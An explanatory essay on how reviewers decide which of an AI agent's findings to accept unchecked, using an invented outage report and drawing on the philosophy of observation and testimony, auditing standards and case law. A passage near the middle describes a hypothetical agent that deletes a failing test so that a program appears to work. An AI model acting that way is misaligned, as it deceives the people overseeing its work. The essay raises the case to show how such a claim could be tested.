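# When to accept an AI system's findings without repeating its reasoning

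## What a reviewer is asked to accept

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools, such as web search or code execution. The result of each step goes back into the model, which then produces the next step. Companies and researchers now give agents work that used to take a specialist hours or weeks, such as looking for the fault behind a failed service, looking for security holes in code, proving theorems, and running experiments and writing papers about them. The agent usually returns a written report, and a reviewer has to decide what to do with it. The reviewer may be an engineer, a journal editor, a doctor or the researcher who ordered the work.

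If a reviewer repeated everything the agent did every time, using the agent would save little work. Accepting the whole report unchecked is risky, because agents make mistakes and describe them as fluently as their correct findings. In practice, most reviewers accept some claims and check others, but it is hard to tell which ones need checking.

Take an invented case. One night a company's web service begins to fail. While it is still failing, an AI agent investigates and reports five things to the engineer on duty:

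- (a) The log shows 412 timeouts between 02:00 and 02:40.
- (b) A software release finished at 01:58.
- (c) The release caused the timeouts.
- (d) Undoing the release will stop them.
- (e) No customer data were affected.

A log is a file that a program adds a line to whenever something happens. A timeout is a request that the service didn't answer in the time allowed, and a release is a new version of the software going into use. The engineer has seen none of what the agent saw and must quickly decide whether to undo the release and whether anyone needs to write to customers about their data.

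Each of the five lines is a *finding*, a single statement that a report puts forward as true. Splitting a report into findings helps because a reviewer can usually accept some without accepting all of them. The engineer, for example, may rely on (b) but not yet accept (e). The *record* is the material, other than the agent's prose, that another person can open. For the outage, it includes the log and the release history. In other cases, it may consist of data files, program output, medical images or source documents. The agent's summary of the log is not part of the record, even if it is accurate.

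A *check* is any test that could show a finding to be false. Rereading the report and judging it plausible is not a check, because a false finding can sound as plausible as a true one. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), an economic study of peer review, cites work on AI-generated papers that look plausible even though the reasoning connecting their evidence to their claims is faulty.

### Accepting and believing

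*Acceptance* means using a finding as a premise in further work or action. An engineer who rolls back the release to stop the timeouts has accepted (d), even if they still have doubts.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished acceptance from belief in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). For Cohen, to believe something is to be disposed to feel it true when the question comes up. To accept it is to have a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context, "whether or not one feels ..." (quoted in William Alston, *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*). People can therefore choose what to rely on, even though they cannot simply choose what to feel sure of. Belief also comes in degrees, but on Cohen's account acceptance does not, because a premise is either in use or not.

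Alston's example comes from American football. The captain of the defence has to line up his players before he knows what play the opposing quarterback will call. Experience suggests a run through the middle, so he accepts that one is coming and places his players accordingly, though he isn't sure of it and would be foolish to be. Alston disagrees with Cohen on one point. He counts being ready to use a claim as a premise as part of believing it. Someone who is firmly convinced of a claim therefore gains nothing by also accepting it, and acceptance matters for people who lack that conviction. Reviewers are mostly unsure, like the captain, so the disagreement makes little difference to them.

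Alston also distinguishes accepting a claim from adopting it as a working hypothesis, which he regards as a weaker attitude. This distinction seems less useful for a reviewer, because if (c) is false, an engineer who undid the release has lost the same amount of time whether they accepted (c) or only adopted it as a working hypothesis.

The phrase "in a particular context" matters because a reviewer can accept a finding for one purpose and not for another. The engineer could accept (c) as a reason to undo the release tonight, which is easy to reverse, and without being inconsistent refuse to accept it as the basis for a claim against the supplier who wrote the software. Problems arise when people accept a finding for one purpose and gradually start using it for another.

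Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, describe how the drift happens in research. By "verification debt" they mean the checking that somebody still has to do before anyone can rely on a claim. In their account, an unchecked idea does no damage as long as people can see that it is provisional. The debt begins when somebody uses the idea to design an experiment or as a premise for another claim. Each further step makes a mistake more damaging and the original basis harder to reconstruct. An idea can carry this debt whether or not it is correct. In the outage, (c) is harmless as a suggestion on the engineer's screen, but it carries verification debt once another team has rewritten the company's release procedure around it.

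### The conclusion or the argument

People often say they accept a result without saying whether they mean its conclusion or the argument for it. Here the conclusion is that the release caused the timeouts. The agent's argument might be that the release finished two minutes before the timeouts began and that nothing else had changed. If the release was at fault, undoing it will help even if the agent's reasoning was poor, so an engineer who just wants the service back needs only the conclusion. A colleague who plans to reuse the reasoning in the next outage needs the argument to be sound as well. A journal referee usually vouches both that the theorem is true and that the proof on the page proves it.

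A result can be true even when the original argument for it is flawed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes the generalized quantum Stein's lemma, a result in quantum information theory that appeared in 2010 and that other researchers used widely. Thirteen years later, a gap was found in the proof. Mathematicians have since found a new proof, and a computer has checked it. Researchers who had built on the lemma in the meantime had therefore accepted a true conclusion, but anyone who had vouched for the original proof was mistaken.

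On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It released a long paper and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean version does not match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If he is right, a reader who wants only the answer can rely on the Lean check, but a referee cannot use it to verify the paper's proof because the computer checked a different argument.

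A reviewer who does not check an argument still needs some ground for accepting its conclusion. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, describes how OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central open problem in geometry, spared the number theorist Dongryul Kim several technical complications in his own work. Kim had little ground for relying on the proof, because it had not yet passed any verification and he did not know whether anybody understood it. Mathematicians in this position can state their own theorem on the condition that the borrowed one holds, which at least makes the doubt explicit.

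Referees cannot always certify a proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that referees worked for years on the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, and could not certify it. The proof was later certified by machine. Some readers also want the argument for its own sake. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, insists in the same Financial Times article that mathematicians need to know why something is true as well as that it is true. Gusev and Bernal Neira would call reading a checked proof for that purpose learning rather than review. That seems right, but such reading is no less important to mathematics.

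### Re-derivation and other checks

*Re-derivation* means working through the reasoning again from the same starting material. For (c), the engineer would take the log, the release history and whatever else the agent used, and investigate the outage from scratch. This is slow, and it is less safe than it sounds because a second person who starts from the same material can make the same mistake. Four other acts also count as checks and usually take less work.

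The engineer can open the cited record. For (a), this means counting the timeouts in the log between 02:00 and 02:40, which takes a few minutes if the agent has named the file. Checking takes more work when an agent has not pointed to the exact place. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) that a careful reader of an AI-written scientific report spends most of their effort tracing which passage supports which sentence rather than reading.

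The engineer can also test a consequence of (c) without retracing the steps that led the agent to it. If the release caused the timeouts, servers that never received it should have kept answering normally. A log full of timeouts from one such server would be strong evidence against (c). A server that kept working would support (c) but not prove it.

Some results come with a *certificate*, extra output that lets a reviewer confirm the result with a simple procedure instead of repeating the reasoning that found it. If an agent claims that 8,051 is not a prime number and supplies the factors 83 and 97, the reviewer can confirm the claim with one multiplication. Lean proofs serve a similar purpose for theorems. Few reports on real-world events come with a certificate, and the outage report does not.

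The last of the four is to replicate with new data. The engineer could install the same release on a spare copy of the service, send it fresh traffic and watch for timeouts. This can expose a fault in the original record, such as missing log lines, that a re-derivation from the same log would not reveal. Replication is easy here only because software is easy to copy. Repeating a clinical trial may take far more work than rereading the argument drawn from it.

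The length of an agent's answer is a poor guide to how long a reviewer will need to check it. Celik and Al-Hashimi observe that a brief response may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess.

### More output than anyone can read

Reviewers have always had to choose what to look into. AI agents have made the choice harder by producing work faster than people can examine it.

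ScientistTwo is a research system that starts from a published machine-learning paper, tries to beat its method and writes a new paper on the outcome. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) ran the system on 107 problems and obtained 86 papers, at an average cost of about $3,800 and two to three days each. AI reviewing programs scored all 86 papers, and nine human reviewers read the 33 that grew out of one conference, NeurIPS. The gap reflects this choice of sample and doesn't show that the reviewers ran out of time. It does show that a large body of machine-written research can be released with most of it unread by any independent person. The nine reviewers also rated qualities such as soundness and experimental design from 1 to 5, but a good mark for soundness doesn't mean that a reviewer checked each finding.

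Gusev and Bernal Neira, of Purdue University, ran out of time to review their agents' work. They gave groups of agents a field or a topic but no scientific ideas, and within a few weeks had material for 45 potential papers and 8 proposed programmes of laboratory experiments. The agent subscriptions cost $800 a month. If each of the 53 papers and programmes takes three working days to review, one person needs about 160 working days, or more than seven months. They assumed the three-day figure rather than measuring it, and they think it is more likely too low than too high.

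If a field's researchers produce *k* times as many manuscripts and its reviewers' hours stay fixed, the time available for each manuscript falls to roughly 1/*k* of what it was, as *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out. *The Verification Bottleneck* cites estimates that researchers' output rises by 24 to 89 percent after they start using language models, depending on the field and the person. If every author did so and nobody added reviewers, each manuscript would get about 81 to 53 percent of its former review time. That would strain peer review but not yet overwhelm it. However, the estimates concern people who write with a model's help, and agents working alone for weeks, as at Purdue, could raise *k* considerably more.

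A reviewer can err by accepting a false finding or by spending scarce time checking a sound one. OpenAI's release of 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026 carried both risks. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them for errors in less than 24 hours. A reader who had accepted the whole batch would therefore have accepted some mistakes. By late November, about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. If he is right, a reader re-deriving them all would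 spend most of the effort on mathematics that was sound or repairable.

The engineer on night duty can make the same two errors on a smaller scale. If a failing disk caused the timeouts, an engineer who accepts (c) undoes a harmless release, and the service keeps failing. If the release caused them, an engineer who spends two hours re-deriving (c) keeps customers waiting for a fix that was already on the screen. More caution makes the first error less likely but the second more likely, unless a quicker check is available. Looking at one server that never received the release might have prevented both errors.

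## The difference between observing and inferring

The engineer can settle line (a) of the outage report by counting entries in the log, but can't settle (c) that way because the log records timeouts, not their causes. It seems natural to say that the agent observed the timeouts and inferred the cause, and to trust the observation more than the inference. Philosophers of science have argued since at least the 1950s about whether the two can be separated this cleanly. Most of their accounts would not help an engineer sort the report's five lines into observations and inferences, but parts of them combine into a definition that would.

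### What philosophers have meant by observation

In *Patterns of Discovery*, the philosopher of science Hanson (1965) imagined two astronomers watching the sun rise. Johannes Kepler held that the earth moves and the sun stands still, and Tycho Brahe held the reverse. Hanson rejected the usual view that both men see the same thing and then interpret it differently, because he thought nobody takes that second step. A surgeon sees that a wound is septic without first seeing a patch of colour and working out what it means. A visitor without medical training looks at the same wound and doesn't see that it is septic. Hanson called seeing "theory-laden", meaning that what people already know shapes what they observe.

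Hanson accepted that the two astronomers have something in common. Each could draw the bright disc he sees on the horizon, and the other would recognise the drawing. But Hanson traced even this agreement to knowledge they share. A physicist and a baby looking at an X-ray tube share far less knowledge, so they see far less in common.

Wilfrid Sellars reached a similar conclusion by examining language in his 1956 essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind". He argued that someone who looks at an object and says "This is green" expresses knowledge only if they also know that such remarks, in normal conditions, reliably indicate that something is green. On his view, nobody can know even one fact by observation without also knowing some general facts.

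In *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Robert Brandom says that observation, on Sellars's account, takes two abilities. The first is responding reliably to a kind of thing, as a parrot can when trained to squawk "That's red" at red objects. The second is knowing what follows from the response, for example that a red thing is coloured and isn't green. The parrot lacks the second ability, so its squawk isn't a report. A person with both abilities makes an observation whenever they respond without reasoning their way to the answer, whatever the report is about.

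Brandom's example is a physicist watching a cloud chamber, a device in which subatomic particles leave trails of vapour. With enough training, the physicist can report a mu-meson (now called a muon) on sight. If a colleague challenges the report, the physicist can instead report "a hooked vapour trail" and infer the particle from the trail. The first report was still an observation, because the physicist did not reach it by inference. Brandom considers the report of the trail safer because the physicist is more reliable about trails than about mu-mesons, and because recognising a trail takes less training, so more people can do it.

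In another of Sellars's examples, John, who works in a tie shop, discovers that under electric light he mistakes some blue ties for green ones. He learns to say, more cautiously, "It looks green" instead of "It's green". Brandom thinks John is giving the same trained response but withholding the claim that the tie is green. On this reading, "looks" sentences are not reports at all. Coates and de Vries (2010), in *Brandom's Two-Ply Error*, argue that Sellars's text does not support it. Agents produce similar sentences, such as "the log appears to show 412 timeouts", and it is often unclear whether the agent is claiming anything about the log. An engineer can check the number of timeouts by counting the lines, without settling the philosophical dispute.

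Dudley Shapere (1982), in *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy*, used a physics experiment to extend the idea of observation further beyond eyesight. Physicists said that they could directly observe the centre of the Sun by catching neutrinos, which pass through matter almost without interacting with it, whereas light from the centre interacts with matter many times on its way out. Ahmed (2025), in *The epistemological status of the direct and indirect observation distinction*, quotes Shapere's definition, which requires a suitable receptor to receive information from the object without interference. The receptor can be an instrument. Physicists need a lot of theory to interpret a neutrino detector's readings, but Shapere didn't think that this made the result an inference. He kept that word for conclusions that people have some specific reason to doubt.

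*Shapere on Observation*, a critical reply to the paper, points out that the definition is absolute, whereas the examples are a matter of probability. A neutrino from the Sun's centre has very probably arrived undisturbed, but Shapere gives no figure for how probable is enough.

Bas van Fraassen, whom Ahmed also quotes, defines observation as perception without instruments, and says people detect what they find out through instruments. He still counts seeing Jupiter's moons through a telescope as observation, because astronauts close to the moons could see them unaided. Nobody could get close enough to see an electron. Van Fraassen wanted to know which parts of a scientific theory people have reason to believe in, and his distinction may suit that purpose. In the outage, it would make nearly everything detected rather than observed, because the engineer perceives text on a screen and nobody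 can perceive a timeout.

### A definition for reviewers

Brandom's account would separate (a) from (c) if the engineer knew how the agent had arrived at each, but a reader of the report usually can't tell. The agent may have run a program that counted 412 lines, or it may have skimmed part of the log and guessed, and the sentence would be the same either way. A reviewer needs a test that uses only the sentence and the record.

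The physicist's retreat suggests one: when challenged, the physicist moves to a statement that more people can confirm by looking. Hanson would add that those people must share some knowledge of how to look. An *observation report* is a finding that a competent reader can confirm from the record, using an agreed rule for reading it, without adding a premise about the world. An *inference* is a finding that goes beyond the record and so depends on at least one further premise. These definitions classify statements rather than experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* describes a similar earlier shift, when philosophers turned from what scientists observe to the logic of their reports.

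A rule of reading for (a) might be to count every line with a timeout code stamped between 02:00 and 02:40. If the service retries every failed request once and logs both attempts, 412 lines could come from only 206 requests. An agent that counted lines and an engineer who counted requests would then disagree, even though neither had misread anything. Whether a finding is an observation report therefore depends on which rule its readers have agreed on.

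Whether a finding is an observation or an inference depends partly on what its reader counts as the record. Suppose an agent reports that a server ran out of memory. The report is an inference if the engineer reading it has only the log of slow responses, but an observation if the engineer also has the server's memory readings.

Physicists have had the same difficulty with gravitational waves, ripples in space and time that moving masses give off. In 2016 the LIGO and Virgo teams announced the first direct detection, made with instruments on Earth. Decades earlier, astronomers had used radio signals to show that a pair of orbiting stars was losing energy, as expected if it was giving off gravitational waves. Most people call the earlier result indirect. Ahmed discusses the objection that the two cases look much alike if the pair of stars counts as part of the detector. The philosopher Jamee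 Elder replies that physicists can test and calibrate the instrument by intervening on it, but they cannot intervene on the stars.

Elder's reply also applies to logs. An engineer can cause a timeout on purpose and see whether a line appears in the log, which is a good reason to treat the log as a record of timeouts. An archive that nobody can test this way is still a record, but a reader learns less about the world from it.

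The reviewer can apply the definition quickly by asking whether some fact outside the record could make the finding false while every entry in the record stayed the same. If so, the finding is an inference. This test classifies the five lines of the outage report as follows.

| Finding | What a reader can confirm from the record | What the finding adds |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The log shows 412 timeouts between 02:00 and 02:40. | The number of matching lines | Nothing |
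| (b) A software release finished at 01:58. | An entry in the release history with that time | The program that wrote the entry worked, and its clock was right |
| (c) The release caused the timeouts. | The recorded order of the two events | Nothing else was responsible |
| (d) Undoing the release will stop them. | Nothing yet | The release is at fault and did no lasting damage |
| (e) No customer data were affected. | What the agent's searches returned | The searches covered every relevant place and would have turned up any harm |

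Line (a) is an observation report only because of the words "the log shows". Without them, "There were 412 timeouts" would be an inference, since the log may have lost lines while the service was failing.

Line (b) lacks those words, so strictly speaking it is also an inference. Most engineers would treat it as shorthand for the entry in the release history, which is usually harmless but could matter here. If the release system's clock ran five minutes slow, the release actually finished at 02:03, three minutes after the first timeouts, and the case for (c) would be much weaker.

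The premises behind (d) are easy to get wrong. If the release has damaged a database, undoing the release may not help even though (c) is true. And (d) may come true when (c) is false, because undoing a release often restarts the servers and a restart can clear an unrelated fault. So an engineer who sees the timeouts stop hasn't confirmed what caused them.

### Hard cases

Even a count can depend on inference, because someone has to decide what to count. Suppose an agent reads 200 customer complaints and reports that 63 concern billing. One customer writes, "You charged me for a parcel that never arrived," which could be a complaint about billing or delivery. If the company has a written rule that any complaint mentioning a charge counts as billing, a reader can apply it and confirm or correct the 63. If the agent sorted each complaint by what seemed to be its main subject, the reader has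 no agreed rule to apply, and the number depends on the agent's judgement of what each customer mainly cared about.

If the agent labels each complaint in a spreadsheet, a reader can confirm that 63 rows are labelled "billing", but the labels are still the agent's conclusions. They have to be checked against the record, which is the complaints themselves. To test whether the labelling rule is clear, two people could independently label the same 20 complaints. If they mostly agree, the rule is probably clear enough for the count to work as an observation report.

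A tumour that is "visible" on a scan is harder to classify, because Hanson and Brandom both seem right about the radiologist. An experienced radiologist sees a tumour much as the surgeon sees a septic wound, without reasoning from grey patches. The finding is still an inference by the working definition, because a biopsy could show that the patch is scar tissue and the scan would look the same. A second radiologist can confirm from the scan alone only that there is a bright area of a certain size, outline and position. Calling it a tumour adds the premise that areas like this one, in patients like this one, are tumours.

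Calling the radiologist's diagnosis an inference shows where a mistake could occur. It is no criticism of the radiologist, who may be right nearly every time. If the bright area is there but the patient has no tumour, looking at the scan again will not reveal the error. Security reports raise a similar problem. A reviewer can often confirm that a flaw exists by triggering it, but its severity depends on who could exploit it.

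A screening programme can change what counts as an observation by agreeing on definitions. It might define as "suspicious" any scan that shows an area above a certain width with an irregular edge. "The scan is suspicious" is then an observation report, because it means only that the scan meets the definition. Patients and doctors may still hear it as "there is probably a tumour", which is an inference.

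When an agent reports that it found nothing, readers usually conclude that nothing is there. That conclusion assumes that the agent looked everywhere that matters and that its search could have detected the thing if it was present. A reader can confirm from the record that a particular search of particular files returned no results, but the rest is inference. The record of an empty search gives little sign of whether the search was bad, because a search for a misspelt name returns nothing, just as a thorough search of a clean system does.

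Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the search. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone looks, that the outage affected customer data. Let *s* be the chance that the agent's search would reveal this if it had happened, and assume that the search never gives a false alarm. After an empty search, the chance that data were affected is

*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

If *p* is 10 percent and the search would catch 90 percent of such cases, an empty result lowers the chance to about 1 percent. If the search would catch only half of them, the chance falls to about 5 percent. A search of the wrong files has an *s* of zero and leaves the chance at 10 percent. But the agent can truthfully write the same sentence in all three cases.

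For (e), the engineer should ask which files the agent searched and what it searched for. The engineer can also test the search by opening a dummy customer account in some irregular way and running the search again. If the search misses the dummy account, the first empty result is weak evidence about the real accounts.

Statements about what an agent intended are always inferences under this definition. Suppose one AI agent reviews another's work and reports, "The agent deleted the failing test so that the program would appear to work." The record of commands confirms the deletion. It may also contain a working note in which the first agent wrote that it should remove the test. A statement that the note exists is an observation report, but a statement that it gives the real reason for the deletion is an inference, because a model's written explanation may not match what produced its behaviour.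 The finding also depends on AI agents having intentions in some useful sense.

A reviewer can still test such a finding by running the agent several times on the same job, sometimes with the test failing and sometimes with it passing. If the agent deletes the test only when it fails, routine tidying is a poor explanation. Reviewers who only need to repair the program can restore the test without working out what the agent intended.

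### How auditors, intelligence analysts and courts handle it

ISA 500 is the international standard on the evidence auditors gather when they check a company's accounts. Under the version that took effect in December 2009, evidence that auditors obtain directly is generally more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly or by inference. The standard's example concerns a control, a procedure that guards against error or fraud, such as a second signature on large payments. Watching staff apply the control is better evidence than asking them whether they do.

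The same standard allows exceptions to this ranking and warns about the limits of observation. An auditor sees only what happens while watching, and staff may behave differently because an auditor is there. The auditor who saw two signatures on Tuesday still has to infer that payments had two signatures all year.

By this ranking, someone who reads an agent's report is like the auditor who asks. The agent may have opened the log, but the reader knows its contents only from the agent's report. Line (a) becomes direct evidence for the engineer once they open the log too.

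The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires US intelligence analysts to distinguish the underlying information in their reports from their assumptions and judgements. A judgement is a conclusion they draw from information, analysis and assumptions together. When an argument depends on an assumption, they must state the assumption and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

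An agent following this directive would have to rewrite (c). It would give the two recorded times as information, state the assumption that nothing else had changed that night, and offer the cause as a judgement. It would also say that the judgement loses most of its support if somebody had changed, say, the network settings as well. The engineer would then know what to look up. An analyst who labels something as information isn't vouching for it, because the directive separately requires a description of how good the sources are.

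The US Supreme Court considered whether a similar line should control what a jury hears. In 1982 a Navy training plane crashed in Alabama, killing both pilots. A Navy investigator concluded that pilot error was the most probable cause. The pilots' spouses sued the plane's manufacturer, blaming a loss of engine power. Federal rules of evidence let courts admit "factual findings" from official investigations that they would otherwise exclude as hearsay. The appeals court held that this phrase did not cover the investigator's opinions, including the one about pilot error.

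In *Beech Aircraft Corp. v. Rainey* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading. The justices saw no workable way to base admissibility on a distinction between fact and opinion. They held that a conclusion may go to the jury if it rests on a factual investigation and is trustworthy. In assessing trustworthiness, judges can consider how soon the investigation took place, the investigator's skill and any motive to favour one side. The rule has since been reworded, but it still covers factual findings from authorised investigations, and it now requires the objecting party to show that a report is untrustworthy.

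The Court declined to use the distinction between fact and opinion in place of asking whether the report was reliable. The decision doesn't show that the two are the same. A jury that hears the investigator's conclusion can still reject it, and the other side can attack its premises. A reviewer who reads an agent's report also has good reason to ask whether it is reliable, rather than rely on that distinction.

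### Accepting observations and checking inferences

A tempting policy is to accept every observation report and check every inference. The argument for the first half runs as follows.

1. An observation report adds no premise about the world to what is in the record.
2. It can therefore be false only if the agent misread the record, misapplied the rule of reading, or invented an entry or put it in the wrong place.
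3. A competent reader who opens the record can catch any of these errors.
4. So a reviewer may accept observation reports without checking them.

The first three steps follow fairly directly from the definition, but the fourth does not follow from them. A reader who could catch an error may never open the record, and an agent's miscount does the same damage however easy it would have been to spot. To reach step 4, the reviewer also needs to know that this agent rarely makes such errors, which the definition can't establish because it doesn't describe any particular agent.

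The argument for the second half has a similar gap.

1. An inference depends on at least one premise that the record does not establish.
2. That premise can be false even if the agent read the record perfectly.
3. So a reviewer must check every inference before accepting it.

However, a premise can be open to doubt in principle even when nobody has reason to doubt it. If the engineer already knows that the company's clocks agree to within a second, she gains nothing by checking (b) for clock errors. Whether to check also depends on how the finding will be used. (c) may be good enough for undoing the release tonight even though its main premise is untested.

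A reviewer can check a reported observation against the record. To check an inference, the reviewer also has to find the premise that was added to what the record shows, then test either that premise or something that would follow if the inference were true.

Hanson's work suggests an objection to the whole scheme: if all observation is theory-laden, then every finding depends on premises and none is an observation report. *Observation and Growth in Scientific Knowledge* (1986) criticizes philosophers for using the word "ladenness" to explain too many of the connections between theory and observation. At least two of those connections matter to a reviewer, and they need different answers to the objection.

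One objection is that readers need theory to read a record at all. The definition allows for this, since it requires an agreed rule rather than a reader with no beliefs. It is hard to apply only where readers dispute the rule. Hanson describes two microbiologists looking at the same stained cell, where one sees a Golgi body, a part of the cell, and the other sees a clot produced by the staining. They have no agreed rule for telling the two apart, so "the slide shows a Golgi body" is an inference for this pair. They can still agree that there is a dark cluster at a certain spot. If biologists later settle the question about staining, the same sentence can become an observation report.

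Agreement of this kind does not guarantee truth, because everyone who shares a rule can be wrong together. Sellars thought this was tolerable. He held that science is rational because it corrects itself and can put any claim in jeopardy, "though not all at once". An engineer who doubts the timeout codes can test them tonight while trusting the clocks, then test the clocks tomorrow.

The other connection is more worrying, and here the objection seems correct. Hanson noted that a scientist's outlook can determine which data seem relevant. An agent that suspects the release early on may report the release and the timeouts but leave out a disk warning at 01:50. Both (a) and (b) could then be accurate and still mislead the engineer about (c). Checking each reported line would not reveal the omission. The engineer would have to read a part of the record that the agent did not cite, and the definition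 does not help in choosing which part.

Ahmed's paper supports a different objection, that a well-tested inference can be safer than a careless observation. Even when a football referee calls a foul with a clear view, the officials check the video if an assistant referee disputes the call. People first trusted early thermometers because the readings agreed with how warm things felt. Later they used the readings to correct their sense of warmth, although thermometers, unlike touch, depend on theory about heat and expansion. Ahmed concludes that the directness of an observation does not determine its reliability. Reliability depends on the method and the theories involved in each case.

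The referee is a weaker example against the working definition than against van Fraassen's. The referee's memory is not a record, because nobody else can inspect it, but the video is, and officials can replay it as often as they like. The thermometer example still shows that the objection is sound in general. Suppose an agent skims long logs and gets one count in ten wrong. It also infers that a server is down whenever the server stops sending its regular signal, and engineers have found this inference correct 99 times in 100. The engineers should trust this inference more than the agent's counts.

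The order does hold within a single argument. The agent's case for (c) rests on (a), (b) and the premise that nothing else was responsible. If the engineer is 95 percent sure of each of (a) and (b) and 90 percent sure of the premise, and the three are independent, the chance that all three hold is about 81 percent. Adding a premise can never raise that figure. The release may still be at fault for reasons the agent didn't give, so 81 percent measures the strength of this argument, not the chance that (c) is true.

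The 95 percent figure needs a source. By sorting the report into observation reports and inferences, the engineer learns that (c) needs a premise that (a) does not. But to find out how often the agent miscounts, someone has to compare a sample of its counts with the logs.

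## Whether an AI system's word is a reason to believe

When an AI agent reports that a log contains 412 timeouts, an engineer who hasn't opened the log has only the agent's word for it. People learn many things by being told, including their own dates of birth and the distance to the Moon. Philosophers call this kind of telling *testimony*, whether or not it happens in court, and have argued since the eighteenth century about when a hearer may believe it. If an AI system's report is testimony, or works enough like it, a reviewer may sometimes have a right to accept a finding on the system's word alone.

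### Trust as a default and trust that has to be earned

Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, imagines asking a stranger where she grew up. She says "Spokane," and the listener has no evidence either way about whether she is trustworthy. A follower of David Hume would withhold belief, because Hume held that testimony deserves belief only as far as experience shows that such reports tend to be true. Thomas Reid held that hearers may take people at their word unless they have a reason for doubt, so his followers would believe her. Philosophers now call Hume's position *reductionism* because it reduces the authority of testimony to that of other evidence, such as perception and past experience.

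Hume's position is hard to apply strictly, even to people, though it seems the obvious one for software, which careful buyers test before they rely on it. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody has personally checked enough reports against the facts to show that testimony is generally reliable. Most of the facts people would use for the check also came from testimony.

John Hardwig argued in 1985 and 1991 that modern science depends on scientists trusting one another. Koskinen (2023) sets out his reasoning in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*. Research teams divide their work among specialists, and no member has the time or skill to check everyone else's part, so none has the whole justification for the team's result. Either only the team as a whole knows the result, or a scientist can know it by trusting colleagues in place of some of the evidence.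 Hardwig also thought that beliefs from testimony are often better founded than beliefs from direct evidence. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024) quote him on this in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios* and describe a patient with an odd mark on one leg, who does better to believe a dermatologist than to judge the mark unaided.

If Hardwig is right, nobody can reasonably insist that reviewers re-derive a finding before they accept it, since scientists don't do this for each other. But he wasn't defending trust in every source. Koskinen points out that scientists control their trust in one another through training, peer review, and documentation that lets others check their work. A reviewer who applies Hardwig's argument to an AI system needs comparable controls.

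### The case for accepting by default

A reviewer who sides with Reid could argue like this:

1. A person may accept what a source presents to them as true, provided that they understand it and have no stronger reason against it.
2. An AI system's report presents its findings as true, in words that the reviewer understands.
3. The reviewer has no stronger reason against them.
4. So the reviewer may accept them.

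The opening premise is the Acceptance Principle, which Tyler Burge defended in his 1993 paper "Content Preservation". Burge uses "accept" to mean "believe", not "use as a premise". Someone with a right to believe a finding can usually use it as a premise too, but may want more support before relying on it when much is at stake.

Burge defended the principle with an argument as well as an appeal to common practice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he argued that intelligible speech is a sign of thought, that thought is a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources generally present the truth. Rational people sometimes lie, but Burge replied that one function of reason is to present the truth whatever the speaker's interests. A liar may act sensibly but goes against this function, so a hearer may presume that a rational speaker is sincere unless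 there is a special reason to think otherwise.

Graham doubts that this works, because a thing can have a function without usually fulfilling it. A rabbit's mechanism for detecting danger may give more false alarms than real ones, but it still detects danger often enough to keep rabbits alive. Similarly, a company can give an agent the function of reporting truthfully by training it to do so, without most of its reports being truthful. Graham also points out that much testimony passes on what somebody perceived and can be no more reliable than their perception. So even a perfectly rational agent could give a false report because it misread the log.

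Burge's argument may not apply to AI systems. Graham notes that it covers any rational source, including a Martian, so being a machine does not rule an agent out. But the argument infers a rational source from intelligible words, and that inference is weaker for AI systems. For most of history, hardly anything except a person could produce pages of sensible prose. A language model learns to produce it from patterns in a vast quantity of human writing, and philosophers disagree about whether this makes the model rational. If it doesn't, the fact that a finding makes sense is no evidence that it is true, and the agent's invented findings make sense too.

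Burge's notion of a right to believe raises a further difficulty. On Graham's reading, a hearer has this right if trusting what people say is reliable in normal conditions, roughly those in which humans evolved and learned language. The hearer keeps the right in abnormal conditions, such as when talking to a habitual liar, as long as they don't realize the conditions are abnormal. So a person can have a full right to believe something that is probably false. This may excuse the person, but it does little to help a reviewer who wants the service running again. An engineer who knows that a machine wrote the report also has some reason to think that conditions are no longer normal.

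Elizabeth Fricker rejects the Acceptance Principle even for human speakers. In "Against Gullibility" (1994) she argued that a hearer must watch each speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence, and must have grounds for trusting that speaker on the subject in question. She does not ask hearers to prove that testimony in general is reliable, so she avoids Coady's objection. Burge's defenders can reply that most hearers already watch for such signs without noticing. Even so, Burge would allow a hearer to believe a source they know nothing about, and Fricker would not.

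Fricker's requirement is harder to meet for an AI's report than for a colleague's. A colleague who is guessing may hesitate or give vague answers when asked for details. An agent's guesses can read like its careful counts, so the engineer would need grounds for trusting the report that come from outside it.

### Whether a machine can testify

Many philosophers would object that an AI system doesn't present anything as true because it cannot testify. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three reasons for this view in these philosophers' work: machines have no intentions, nobody can hold them accountable, and they cannot be objects of trust.

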